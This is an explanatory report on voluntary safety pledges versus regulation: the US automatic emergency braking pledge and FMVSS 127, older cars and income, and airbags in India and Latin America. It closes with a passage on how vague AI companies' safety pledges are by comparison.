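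Later evaluations confirm that ESC works in a wider range of vehicles. Using data on fatal crashes through 2011, Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, found that ESC reduced fatal crashes in which a rollover was essentially the first event by 60% in cars and 74% in light trucks. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, included crashes of all severities from 2013 to 2015 and found that ESC reduced the risk of similar rollovers by 47.7%, after adjusting for speed and vehicle type. Webb's study measures the effect of ESC rather than the effect of the rule, so it doesn't show how many cars would have had ESC without the rule.

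NHTSA estimates that ESC saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and about 7,000 from 2011 to 2015. These totals are conservative because they count only single-vehicle crashes and only models on which ESC was standard. In 2015, another 1,351 people died in the kinds of crash that ESC can prevent, in models that offered it as an option, but crash records do not show how many of them were in cars without it.

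## Automatic emergency braking: the 2016 pledge and its results

In March 2016, twenty companies that sold more than 99% of new cars and light trucks in the United States pledged to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on at least 95% of them. Carmakers never made a joint pledge like this for ESC. All twenty companies met the main deadline in 2023, and the last stage ended successfully in 2026. But they could meet the pledge with weak systems that did not brake for pedestrians. A much stricter federal rule does not apply until September 2029, and NHTSA now wants to postpone it to 2031.

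An AEB system monitors the road ahead with radar, cameras or both. A forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely crash. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently. The pledge covered the warning and crash imminent braking but not dynamic brake support.

### What the companies promised

NHTSA and IIHS brokered the pledge, starting with ten carmakers in September 2015. It had three deadlines:

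| Vehicles that count | Share that must have AEB | Production year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,500 pounds, with manual transmissions left out if the company wishes | 95% | September 2022 to August 2023 |
| Up to 8,500 pounds, including manual transmissions | 95% | September 2024 to August 2025 |
| Everything up to 10,000 pounds | 95% | September 2025 to August 2026 |

The weights are maximum loaded weights, so the last stage brought in heavy pickups and large vans. In a letter to NHTSA, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) pointed out another exemption, for models that a company would drop or redesign within 12 months of a deadline.

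IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) lists the minimum performance the pledge required. The system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. It also had to meet some of NHTSA's requirements for how early it warns the driver.

A car could meet this standard and still hit the vehicle in front. One car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph in a single test, and another by slowing from 25 to 20 mph in one test and from 12 to 7 mph in a second. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, the first car would lose 64% of its energy before impact in the 25 mph test, and the second would lose 36%. The pledge set no braking requirement above 25 mph.

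Each company tested its own systems against these limits and reported its progress every year in a public docket. NHTSA and IIHS published the results, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing magazine, helped with the monitoring. Companies could stop reporting once they reached the target, so the reports might not show whether a company later fell below it.

### The yearly counts

About 30% of the companies' vehicles had AEB that met the pledge in the production year ending in August 2017, and about half had it a year later. These are the shares of light vehicles for some of the companies, from NHTSA for 2017 to 2019 and IIHS for the later years:

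| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 96% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | 90% | 92% | 97% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Honda | 30% | 61% | 86% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Ford | 1% | 6% | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Kia | 11% | 13% | 59% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |
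| General Motors | 20% | 24% | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Porsche | 0% | 8% | 38% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| Maserati | 30% | 27% | 69% | 48% | 71% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |

Some of the early figures are unreliable. NHTSA's first progress report listed BMW at 58% for 2017, but the agency's later table lists it at 28%. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros also understate how many of its cars had AEB. Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that the systems met the pledge's requirements, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Part of its later increase therefore probably came from a change in what it reported.

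AEB began mostly as a luxury feature. Only 19% of 2017 models had it as standard, and David Friedman of Consumers Union, then the policy division of Consumer Reports, called the first year's progress "great news for luxury car buyers". Toyota soon became an exception, fitting AEB to 2.2 million of the 2.5 million vehicles it built in the 2018 production year. By 2020, a new Toyota was much more likely to have AEB than a new Porsche or Maserati.

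Other companies kept selling AEB as an extra. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* shows that GM put AEB on 24% of its 2018 vehicles but made it standard on none of its 2019 models. Most GM buyers who got AEB had presumably paid for an option or a more expensive version. Some models from various makes offered AEB only in a premium package with features such as heated seats and chrome trim, according to Consumer Reports' *Automatic Braking for All*.

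GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche reached the target only in the final year. Four of them raised the share of their vehicles with AEB by about 25 percentage points that year. The pledge had no intermediate targets, so until September 2022 a company could keep selling AEB as an option without breaking it.

The deadline is the most likely reason for this late jump. Congress had added some pressure by ordering a federal AEB rule in November 2021, but NHTSA did not propose one until 31 May 2023, when three quarters of the production year had passed. The proposal gave companies four years to comply after the rule became final. Safety ratings had rewarded AEB for years, but these companies still had not fitted it to nearly every car.

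The pledge deserves less credit for the spread of AEB at the companies that moved first. Tesla had AEB on almost all its cars in 2017, and Mercedes-Benz had it on 96%, so both would probably have reached the target anyway. The pledge's effect on Toyota and Honda is harder to judge, because they expanded AEB quickly after making the pledge but years before its deadline.

### What a 95% average allows

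The 2003 agreement on side airbags had a final target of 100% of the vehicles it covered, but the AEB pledge let each company choose one vehicle in 20 to leave out. GM built about 2.8 million light vehicles in the 2017 production year. At that volume, it could leave AEB off 140,000 vehicles a year, all of which could be the same cheap model.

The cheapest versions of a model could lack AEB, as some of Subaru's did. In the 2020 production year, 99% of the Subarus that counted towards the company's target had AEB, but Subaru did not offer it with a manual transmission. Three of its 2021 models came with a manual as standard, so buyers had to pay extra for an automatic to get AEB.

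The average also hid large gaps among heavy pickups and vans. Five of the 20 companies sold vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds in the United States, and these are the shares with AEB:

| Company | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 0% | 100% |
| Nissan | 9% | 100% |
| Ford | 62% | 78% |
| Stellantis | 11% | 47% |
| General Motors | 0% | 6% |

By 2023 GM had already met the 2026 target, although 94% of its heavy vehicles lacked AEB, because IIHS combined them with its lighter ones. If *h* is the heavy share of GM's production, the combined figure is

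98% × (1 − *h*) + 6% × *h*.

This stays at 95% or more as long as *h* is at most about 3%, or just under 4% if rounding favoured GM. A company with few enough heavy vehicles could therefore keep the promise without equipping any of them.

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that the companies had completed the last stage of the pledge. Stellantis finished last, having put AEB on all the heavy vehicles it built from September 2025 to August 2026. IIHS names only Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan as having equipped all their heavy vehicles. Ford and GM had met the combined target earlier and no longer had to report, so their 2023 figures may be well out of date.

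The final target also covered cars with manual transmissions. In 2023, more than three quarters of the companies had already reached 95% with manual cars included. The companies kept the pledge at every stage IIHS reported, but a buyer still could not assume that a particular car had AEB.

### The petition for a law

On 13 January 2016, two months before NHTSA announced the full pledge, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and former NHTSA head Joan Claybrook petitioned the agency to make AEB mandatory on every light vehicle. They wanted dynamic brake support as well as the two functions in the pledge. Consumer Watchdog argued that only a rule would protect all motorists and "not just those in higher income brackets".

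In a May 2016 letter, the Center for Auto Safety described the pledge's weaknesses. Companies could keep charging so much for AEB that many buyers would go without it. They did not have to show on the window sticker how well it worked, so a salesperson could truthfully describe a poor system as meeting the agreement. NHTSA could not order a recall if a system fell short, and a company could abandon its promise without telling the public.

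The group also feared that the pledge would keep the technology at a low level for a decade. Better systems were already on sale. Honda offered one on many 2016 models that could stop a car traveling at 40 mph before it hit a stationary vehicle, and Europe's safety ratings set a similar standard. The group argued that the pledge allowed slower companies to sell marginal systems until at least the 2023 model year.

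NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017 and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2017). It planned to revise its star ratings to reward AEB, and it expected the ratings and the pledge to bring the technology to nearly all light vehicles. It also worried that writing detailed rules for fast-changing software would hold back better designs. The agency promised to keep watching and to consider a rule later.

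NHTSA published minutes of its meetings with carmakers, and these mention a separate meeting in January 2016 that included Consumer Watchdog and Public Citizen. Critics had therefore overstated the case when they called the negotiations secret, though the public did not get the formal chance to comment that it would have had on a proposed rule.

The fear that companies would abandon the pledge also proved unfounded. The complaint about weak tests had more merit, and NHTSA eventually agreed with much of it. In its 2024 rule, attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), the agency wrote that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur in crashes at speeds above those the pledge covered.

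### Was the pledge three years faster than a rule?

NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. The Center for Auto Safety replied that the pledge's first deadline was more than six years away, while the transportation secretary had recently said that writing a rule takes three to four years.

The secretary's estimate covered the time to write a rule, but not the time carmakers then need to redesign their vehicles. When NHTSA denied the petition, it put the whole process, from research to full use in new vehicles, at six to ten years. Earlier rules fit that range. The ESC rule took about six years from Congress's order to the date when every new vehicle had to comply, and the rule for stronger side-impact protection took about ten from its proposal to the date when most new vehicles had to comply.

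If NHTSA had started in January 2016, full compliance would have come between early 2022 and early 2026, based on the same range. The pledge's 95% target applied to vehicles built from September 2022, so the pledge was between eight months slower and a little over three years faster than a rule would have been. NHTSA's estimate is possible but near the favourable end of that range.

A rule might also have made the slower companies install AEB sooner. The ESC rule required each large carmaker to put ESC on 55% of its vehicles about three years after Congress acted. A similar schedule for AEB would have applied from early 2019. In the production year that ended that August, GM had AEB on 29% of its vehicles and Fiat Chrysler on 10%.

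The rule that NHTSA eventually issued applies from September 2029, seven years after the pledge's deadline, but that gap is not a fair measure of how much faster the pledge was. The pledge was one of NHTSA's main reasons for refusing to start a rule in 2017, and the later rule requires much better braking performance.

The pledge probably helped delay a mandate, but it is uncertain how much harm the delay caused. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that AEB was significantly more mature than it had been at the time of the pledge. A rule issued around 2019 would probably have had easier tests than the current one and might not have covered pedestrians at night. But it could still have covered every vehicle and given NHTSA the power to order recalls.

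IIHS takes a more favourable view. Its president, David Harkey, credited the pledge with making AEB standard years before any law required it. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but that estimate depends on how quickly AEB would have spread without the pledge, which nobody can observe.

### What AEB does in real crashes

The largest study of AEB on American roads is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine companies with police reports from 16 states. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that runs PARTS, did the analysis.

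PARTS used much the same method as NHTSA's ESC studies, with vehicles that another driver hit from behind as the control group. Vehicles with AEB struck another from behind 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times. For vehicles without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350. The simple reduction is

1 − (115,248 ÷ 364,432) / (467,649 ÷ 618,350) = 58%.

This overstates AEB's effect, because vehicles that have it are usually newer, and newer vehicles crash less often for other reasons. PARTS estimated the reduction at 49% after adjusting for age, driver, road, weather and other differences. The estimate covers all vehicles built with AEB, including any whose drivers had switched it off.

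A second study of the same vehicles, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), examined crashes by injury severity. AEB reduced rear-end crashes with at least a moderate injury by 55% and those with a serious or fatal injury by 42% (plausible range 36% to 47%). The reduction was smaller for the more severe crashes, but still large enough to make AEB clearly worth having.

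The PARTS results also suggest that the pledge did not stop AEB from improving. AEB prevented 46% of rear-end crashes in 2015 to 2017 models and 52% in 2021 to 2023 models. It was less effective on roads with low speed limits, so the systems companies fitted were evidently useful at speeds well above those in the pledge's tests. Safety ratings probably contributed, because IIHS and NHTSA rewarded better performance than the pledge required.

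But the quality of AEB systems still varied. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB and about 65% met the tests in NHTSA's ratings programme, so roughly a quarter had AEB that had not met those tests. PARTS found that models that failed the tests prevented fewer crashes on the road.

AEB worked less well in the dark, on wet roads, on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. It was also less effective in full-size pickups. Each extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight reduced its effectiveness by about 4%, although PARTS could not fully separate weight from other differences between vehicles.

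This is a poor reason to leave AEB off pickups. An earlier IIHS study found that AEB cut pickups' rear-end crash rate by 43% and that pickups were less likely than other vehicles to have it, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. When a heavy pickup fails to stop, the people most at risk are usually in the smaller vehicle ahead, and they had no say in which equipment the pickup's owner bought.

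Pedestrians benefited much less, and the pledge did not require systems to detect them. PARTS found that systems with pedestrian detection reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with a plausible range of 3% to 14%. IIHS had earlier estimated a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. Even the higher estimate is about half the reduction in rear-end crashes.

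The pledge's omission of pedestrian detection was serious. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States in 2019, while 6,272 pedestrians died in crashes of all kinds. Many companies added pedestrian detection anyway, which IIHS attributes partly to the pedestrian test it introduced in 2019. Ratings and rules matter more for this feature than ordinary demand does, because it protects people other than the buyer.

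### What the federal rule requires

NHTSA issued its AEB rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024, as Congress had ordered. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe its main requirements, which are far stricter than the pledge's:

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 95% of each company's production | All |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
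| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Highest speed at which the brakes must engage | No requirement above 25 mph | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| If a system falls short | No penalty | NHTSA can order a recall |
| Main deadline | Production year from September 2022 | September 2029 |

A car travelling at 62 mph has about six times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. The rule also requires the car to avoid the collision in its tests, while the pledge only required it to slow down. The night tests matter because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

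NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. In 2014 it estimated that crash imminent braking alone would save about 40 lives a year. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more a system can do if it works at high speed and reacts to people, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the newer one includes pedestrians and comes from a different analysis.

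The agency also said that ratings and promises were not enough, because voluntary measures are meant to supplement federal standards rather than replace them. It noted that only about 70% of vehicles had ESC while the technology was part of its ratings programme. It expected similar gaps to persist for the best AEB systems, especially those that protect people outside the vehicle.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

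The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. It argued that existing technology could not meet the requirement to avoid every collision at up to 62 mph, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *NHTSA rejects change to mandatory automatic emergency braking rule* (2024). Traffic Technology Today's *NHTSA rejects Alliance for Automotive Innovation petition on AEB rule* reports that the group also cited the industry's success in keeping the pledge. The Alliance was thus opposing a stronger rule by citing a voluntary pledge that had earlier helped the industry avoid a rule.

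NHTSA granted parts of the petitions in November 2024 but left the main requirements and the deadline in place. Consumer Reports applauded the decision. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called it "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices without doing much for safety.

The Alliance sued on 17 January 2025, asking a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to reconsider recent regulations. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and Harris and colleagues reported that it was still on hold in April 2026.

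On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. The agency still has to take public comments for 60 days and issue a final decision, so the 2029 deadline remains the law as of early December 2026, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the extension as done.

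NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on false alarms, in which a car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind may hit it.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argued that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that about 90% of new cars had some form of AEB. It also said the delay was hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

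The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car can have AEB and still fall far short of passing the new tests. NHTSA's earlier findings are a better argument against the delay. In 2024 the agency reported that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its existing tests. These results led it to conclude that the rule was practicable, though they do not prove that the cars could avoid collisions at 62 mph or in the dark.

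False braking is a real concern, and in 2016 the Center for Auto Safety itself pointed to potentially dangerous faults in early AEB systems. A later deadline could give engineers time to fix the remaining problems, or give companies a reason to put off the work, as delays to the airbag rule did.

The pledge has no further targets, and no federal law yet requires AEB on new cars. Harkey advises buyers to check a vehicle's specifications or ask the dealer whether it has AEB.

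## Used cars and cars sold in poorer countries

US law has required electronic stability control (ESC) on every new car and light truck since September 2011. Twelve years later, about a fifth of the vehicles on American roads were models that had never offered it, even as an option. Rules and pledges for new cars don't change older cars, and they leave out buyers abroad, where the same companies have sold versions with fewer protections.

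### From first sale to most of the fleet

The best record of this delay comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Carmakers introduced ESC in the United States in the 1995 model year, and HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) and its 2015 edition trace what happened next:

| Year | New models with ESC | Registered vehicles with ESC standard or optional |
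|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 23% standard, 14% optional | 7% |
| 2014 | 98% standard, 2% optional | 47% |
| 2023 | 100% standard | 80% |
| 2034 (forecast) | – | 95% |

On this forecast, ESC will reach 95% of the fleet 39 years after it was first sold. The column for new models counts each model equally, regardless of how many were sold, so it does not show a share of sales.

HLDI records whether each model offered a feature as standard, as an option or not at all each year, and counts how many of those vehicles are still registered. To forecast, it assumes that new registrations will grow by 0.7% a year and that cars will leave the road at roughly the rates of the past 30 years. It then uses a statistical model based on model year and calendar year to predict the share of vehicles with the feature.

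The ESC figures overstate how many cars have ESC because they include cars whose buyers declined the option. HLDI lacked the data to correct for this, but it did so for AEB using records from 13 manufacturers. In 2023, AEB was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, but only 27.5% had it. Therefore, only 44% of the vehicles on which AEB was optional had it ((27.5 − 20.6) ÷ 15.7).

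HLDI has also pushed back its forecast for ESC. It now expects the technology to reach 95% of the fleet in 2034, two years later than it predicted in 2015. The older forecast assumed that new registrations would grow by 2% a year, which probably explains part of the difference. Americans are also keeping their cars longer. The average passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, about 10% older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety group. In its newest forecasts, from May 2025, HLDI expects 55% of registered vehicles to have AEB in 2029, about seven years after the pledge's main deadline, the council reports.

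### Does a rule or a pledge shorten the wait?

Mostly, a rule or a pledge changes when the wait begins. HLDI's forecasts give nearly the same gap between the deadline for new cars and 95% of the fleet, whatever the source of the deadline:

| Feature | Deadline for new cars | 95% of the fleet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC | 2011, by law | 2034 | 23 years |
| Rear cameras | 2018, by law | 2040 | 22 years |
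| AEB | 2022, by pledge | 2045 | 23 years |
| Front crash prevention | 2016, by an imagined law | 2039 | 23 years |

The last row comes from the 2015 edition, which estimated how a law covering 2016 models would affect the spread of systems that warn of a crash or brake to avoid it. The law would have moved the 95% date by only six years, from 2045 to 2039.

These gaps are similar because cars wear out at the same rate regardless of why the equipment was installed, and HLDI's method assumes this. The similarity is therefore not evidence that pledges work as well as laws. The method also assumes that a feature spreads slowly through the last few per cent of the fleet. HLDI notes that no feature has yet reached 100% of the fleet, so the 95% dates are less certain than forecasts for the next few years.

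A pledge can still help many people sooner. IIHS's *Loss leaders* (2017) reported a forecast that about 5% of registered vehicles would have AEB in 2021. HLDI's 2022 edition put the actual figure at 18%, and the pledge probably accounts for some of the difference. Yet the 2017 and 2024 forecasts both gave 2045 as the year AEB would reach 95% of registered vehicles. Faster adoption had put AEB in millions more new cars, but the old cars were still on the road.

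The AEB pledge also allows companies to leave AEB off 5% of their vehicles, which a law for every car would not. If companies did so permanently, the share of the fleet with AEB would approach 95% but never exceed it.

Adding safety equipment to old cars would protect their owners sooner, but this has become harder. Filling stations could fit seat belts, whereas electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking depend on sensors, brakes and software that engineers design together. For most owners, the practical way to get these systems is to buy a newer car.

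### Who drives the older cars

People with less money tend to drive older cars. *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* (Pratt and Hagan-Haynes, 2023) reports that in 2017, vehicles in American households earning $15,000 to $24,999 a year were 12.5 years old on average, compared with 8.8 years in households earning $100,000 to $124,999. These averages exclude households without a vehicle, which make up about a quarter of lower-income households.

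*Vehicle safety characteristics in vulnerable driver populations* (2020), by Metzger and colleagues, is the largest study to link income to equipment. It covered 983,372 New Jersey drivers in crashes from 2010 to 2017. It included only drivers who were not at fault in crashes with one responsible driver, on the theory that they are a fairly random sample of people on the road. Each car's age and equipment were found from its identification number. Young drivers in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods had cars with a median age of 11 years, compared with 6 years in the richest fifth. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which announced the results, young drivers from high-income areas were also 53% more likely to have side airbags, and older drivers from those areas were 35% more likely.

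Girasek and Taylor (2010) found much the same in Maryland in an earlier study, *An Exploratory Study of the Relationship between Socioeconomic Status and Motor Vehicle Safety Features*. They matched registered vehicles to the income and education levels of their owners' postal areas. In 13 of 16 comparisons, income or education was significantly related to features such as crash-test ratings, ESC and side airbags. Both studies used the income of areas rather than drivers, so they cannot show how much any one family's budget mattered.

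People also drive old cars for reasons other than money. In a national survey, *Older driver vehicle preferences and perceptions of safety*, 58% of drivers in their seventies said they usually kept a car for at least seven years, compared with 32% of those aged 35 to 54. Older drivers were also less likely to have insisted on safety technology when buying their car. But income was still strongly related to vehicle age among drivers aged 70 and over.

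Old cars are more dangerous in a crash. Ji, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?*, studied 899,273 people in crashes that American police recorded from 2016 to 2024. They found that 0.72% of people in vehicles up to four years old died or had a suspected serious injury, compared with 2.15% of people in vehicles at least 20 years old.

The car explains only part of that difference. People in the oldest vehicles were three times as likely to be unbelted (3.9% against 1.3%), and more of their crashes were in rural areas. These are the odds of death or serious injury in the oldest vehicles relative to the newest, as Ji and colleagues allowed for more of these differences:

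| What the estimate allows for | Relative odds |
|---|---|
| Year of the crash only | 3.05 |
| Also the person's age, sex, seat and belt use, type of vehicle, region, and urban or rural area | 2.34 |
| All of these, plus the driver's age, sex, drinking and speeding | 2.17 |
| The second row, plus time, light, weather, place and speed limit | 2.09 |
| The second row, plus type of collision, rollover and damage | 1.60 |

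The last figure probably understates the car's contribution, since a newer car may suffer less damage because it is safer. The study also covers only people who crashed, so it misses much of the benefit of ESC and AEB, which prevent crashes.

Together, the two sets of results give a rough idea of what the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods means for safety. In the second row's model, the odds of death or serious injury in a crash, relative to the newest vehicles, were 1.14 for vehicles aged five to nine years and 1.50 for those aged 10 to 14. The odds were therefore about 32% higher in an 11-year-old car than in a 6-year-old one. However, Ji and colleagues had no data on income, and poorer drivers may differ in ways that neither study measured, such as the roads they use or how quickly they reach a hospital.

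Kristina Metzger, who led the New Jersey study, pointed out that some used cars with important safety features cost less than $7,000. Used-car buyers often lack the knowledge to find them, however. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022) found that used-car buyers knew less about their own cars' driver-assistance features than new-car buyers did, and trusted those features less. IIHS worried that they would also use the features less, but this is less of a concern for AEB, which works unless someone turns it off. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025) reports that front crash prevention was on in 93% of the vehicles researchers checked at dealerships.

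### Base versions in India and Latin America

Buyers in poorer countries have gone without airbags even in new cars. Global NCAP, a British charity that promotes independent crash tests, published its first results for India in January 2014. It tested the base versions of the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. None had airbags, and all scored zero out of five stars for protecting adults in a frontal crash at 64 km/h (40 mph).

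Airbags would not have been enough in the Alto, Nano and i10 because their bodies were too weak, while those of the Figo and Polo held up. A Polo with two airbags earned four stars, and Volkswagen, which already fitted airbags to its European Polos, stopped selling the Indian version without them.

Other tests by Global NCAP and its partner Latin NCAP show how much the same model name could conceal:

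| Car | Market and year of test | Airbags in the tested car | Adult stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Polo | India, 2014 | None | 0 |
| Volkswagen Polo | India, 2014 | Two | 4 |
| Suzuki Swift | India, 2014 | None | 0 |
| Renault Kwid | India, 2016 | None | 0 |
| Renault Kwid | Brazil, 2017 | Four | 3 |
| Suzuki Swift | Latin America, 2021 | Two | 0 |

The Kwid is the most informative case. Brazil had required front airbags in all new cars since 2014, and Renault gave the Brazilian Kwid a stronger body and two more airbags than the law required. The Swift's 2021 score is not comparable with its 2014 score, because Latin NCAP had made its rating much stricter by then, adding side crashes and electronic stability control (ESC). In Europe, Suzuki sold the Swift with ESC and six airbags as standard.

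In 2016, Nissan was still selling the Tsuru in Mexico. The car was an early-1990s design, and the version without airbags had earned zero stars in 2013. In October 2016, Global NCAP, Latin NCAP and IIHS crashed a Tsuru head-on into a Versa, the cheapest saloon Nissan sold in the United States. The Tsuru's driver would probably have died, while the Versa's would probably have walked away. Just before the test, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru in May 2017.

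### What changed after the ratings

In *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, David Ward, then head of Global NCAP, attributed the fall in American road deaths to a mix of "regulatory push" and "demand pull". India has since had both. Bad publicity led some companies to act quickly, and in 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first Indian-made car to earn five stars from Global NCAP. But carmakers could keep selling cars without airbags until India required a driver's airbag in all new cars from July 2019. It required one for the front passenger by the end of 2021.

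The Indian government then proposed requiring six airbags from October 2022. It postponed the rule by a year and in 2023 dropped it, relying instead on a new voluntary rating programme, Bharat NCAP. In 2025 Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, nevertheless made six airbags standard on several of its cheapest models, including the Alto K10. Ratings and competition probably explain much of this change, although the company had also known for three years that the government might revive the requirement.

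### Could buyers afford the airbags?

The carmakers' first defence was that their cars met Indian law. They did, but India did not require modern crash tests for new models until October 2017, so compliance was little evidence of how a car would perform in a crash.

Their second defence, affordability, deserves more weight. R. C. Bhargava, Maruti Suzuki's chairman, argued that requiring six airbags would hurt sales of small cars. In India, many families who cannot afford a car ride a motorcycle, which is far more dangerous than a car with two airbags. A rule that made cars too expensive for enough families could increase road deaths.

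The size of that risk depends on how much the airbags cost. The government estimated that four extra airbags would cost no more than $75 a car, while JATO Dynamics, a market-research company, estimated $231 or more. On a car costing 350,000 rupees, roughly the price of Maruti's cheapest model in 2022, $231 would add about 5%.

Indian carmakers' passenger vehicle sales rose from about 2.7 million in the year to March 2021 to 4.3 million in the year to March 2025, so requiring two airbags clearly did not severely damage the market. But buyers were moving to larger and more expensive vehicles, and sales of the cheapest cars fell sharply. The airbag requirement may have contributed to that fall, but so may stricter emission rules in 2020 and weak incomes after the pandemic, so the sales figures do not settle the argument.

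The affordability defence is weakest where a company changed course as soon as the results came out, as Volkswagen did with the Polo. It is stronger for a very cheap car with a weak body, which needs an expensive redesign before airbags can do much good.

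## What AI companies have pledged, and to whom

Carmakers' joint pledges specified the protection, the vehicles that had to have it and the deadline. AI companies have mostly promised to take precautions with their models, such as testing them, reporting on them and guarding them against theft. None of their main joint pledges promises every user a particular protection by a particular date.

AI companies have made four main pledges on safety. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. In April 2024 nine companies adopted child-safety principles from Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against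 child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. A month later, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump.

The 2016 pledge on automatic braking had a named feature, a performance test, a share of vehicles to cover, a deadline, a published count and named monitors. The AI pledges have few of these, and neither do the separate promises that companies have made about teenagers:

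| Pledge | Named feature | Performance test | Share covered | Deadline | Published count | Named monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Labels on AI-made audio and images | No | New models above the frontier | No | No | No |
| Child safety, April 2024 | Filtered training data, among others | No | No share stated | No | Some figures from the companies | Thorn collects reports but does not audit them |
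| Seoul, May 2024 | No, a published safety framework | Each company's own thresholds | Frontier models | February 2025, for the framework | No | No |
| Promises on teenagers, 2025–26 | Parental controls and alerts | No | Users known to be teenagers | Varies by company | No joint count | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, controls and audits | No | Frontier models | None reported | None reported | An outside auditor for each company |

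### Which models count

The 2023 pledge's promises about particular models left out every model then on the market. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the pledge, limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded even GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the best available. The limit applied to the promises to test models, report on them, protect them from theft, pay people who find flaws in them and label what they produce.

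Read literally, the pledge also left out many later models. If a company released a new flagship more capable than anything on the market, then a smaller and cheaper model for its free plan, the pledge would cover the flagship but not the smaller model, however many people used it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that in September 2023 the White House began comparing each new model with its own company's best model instead of the best on the market. The pledge then covered new flagships from companies behind the leaders, but still not the smaller model.

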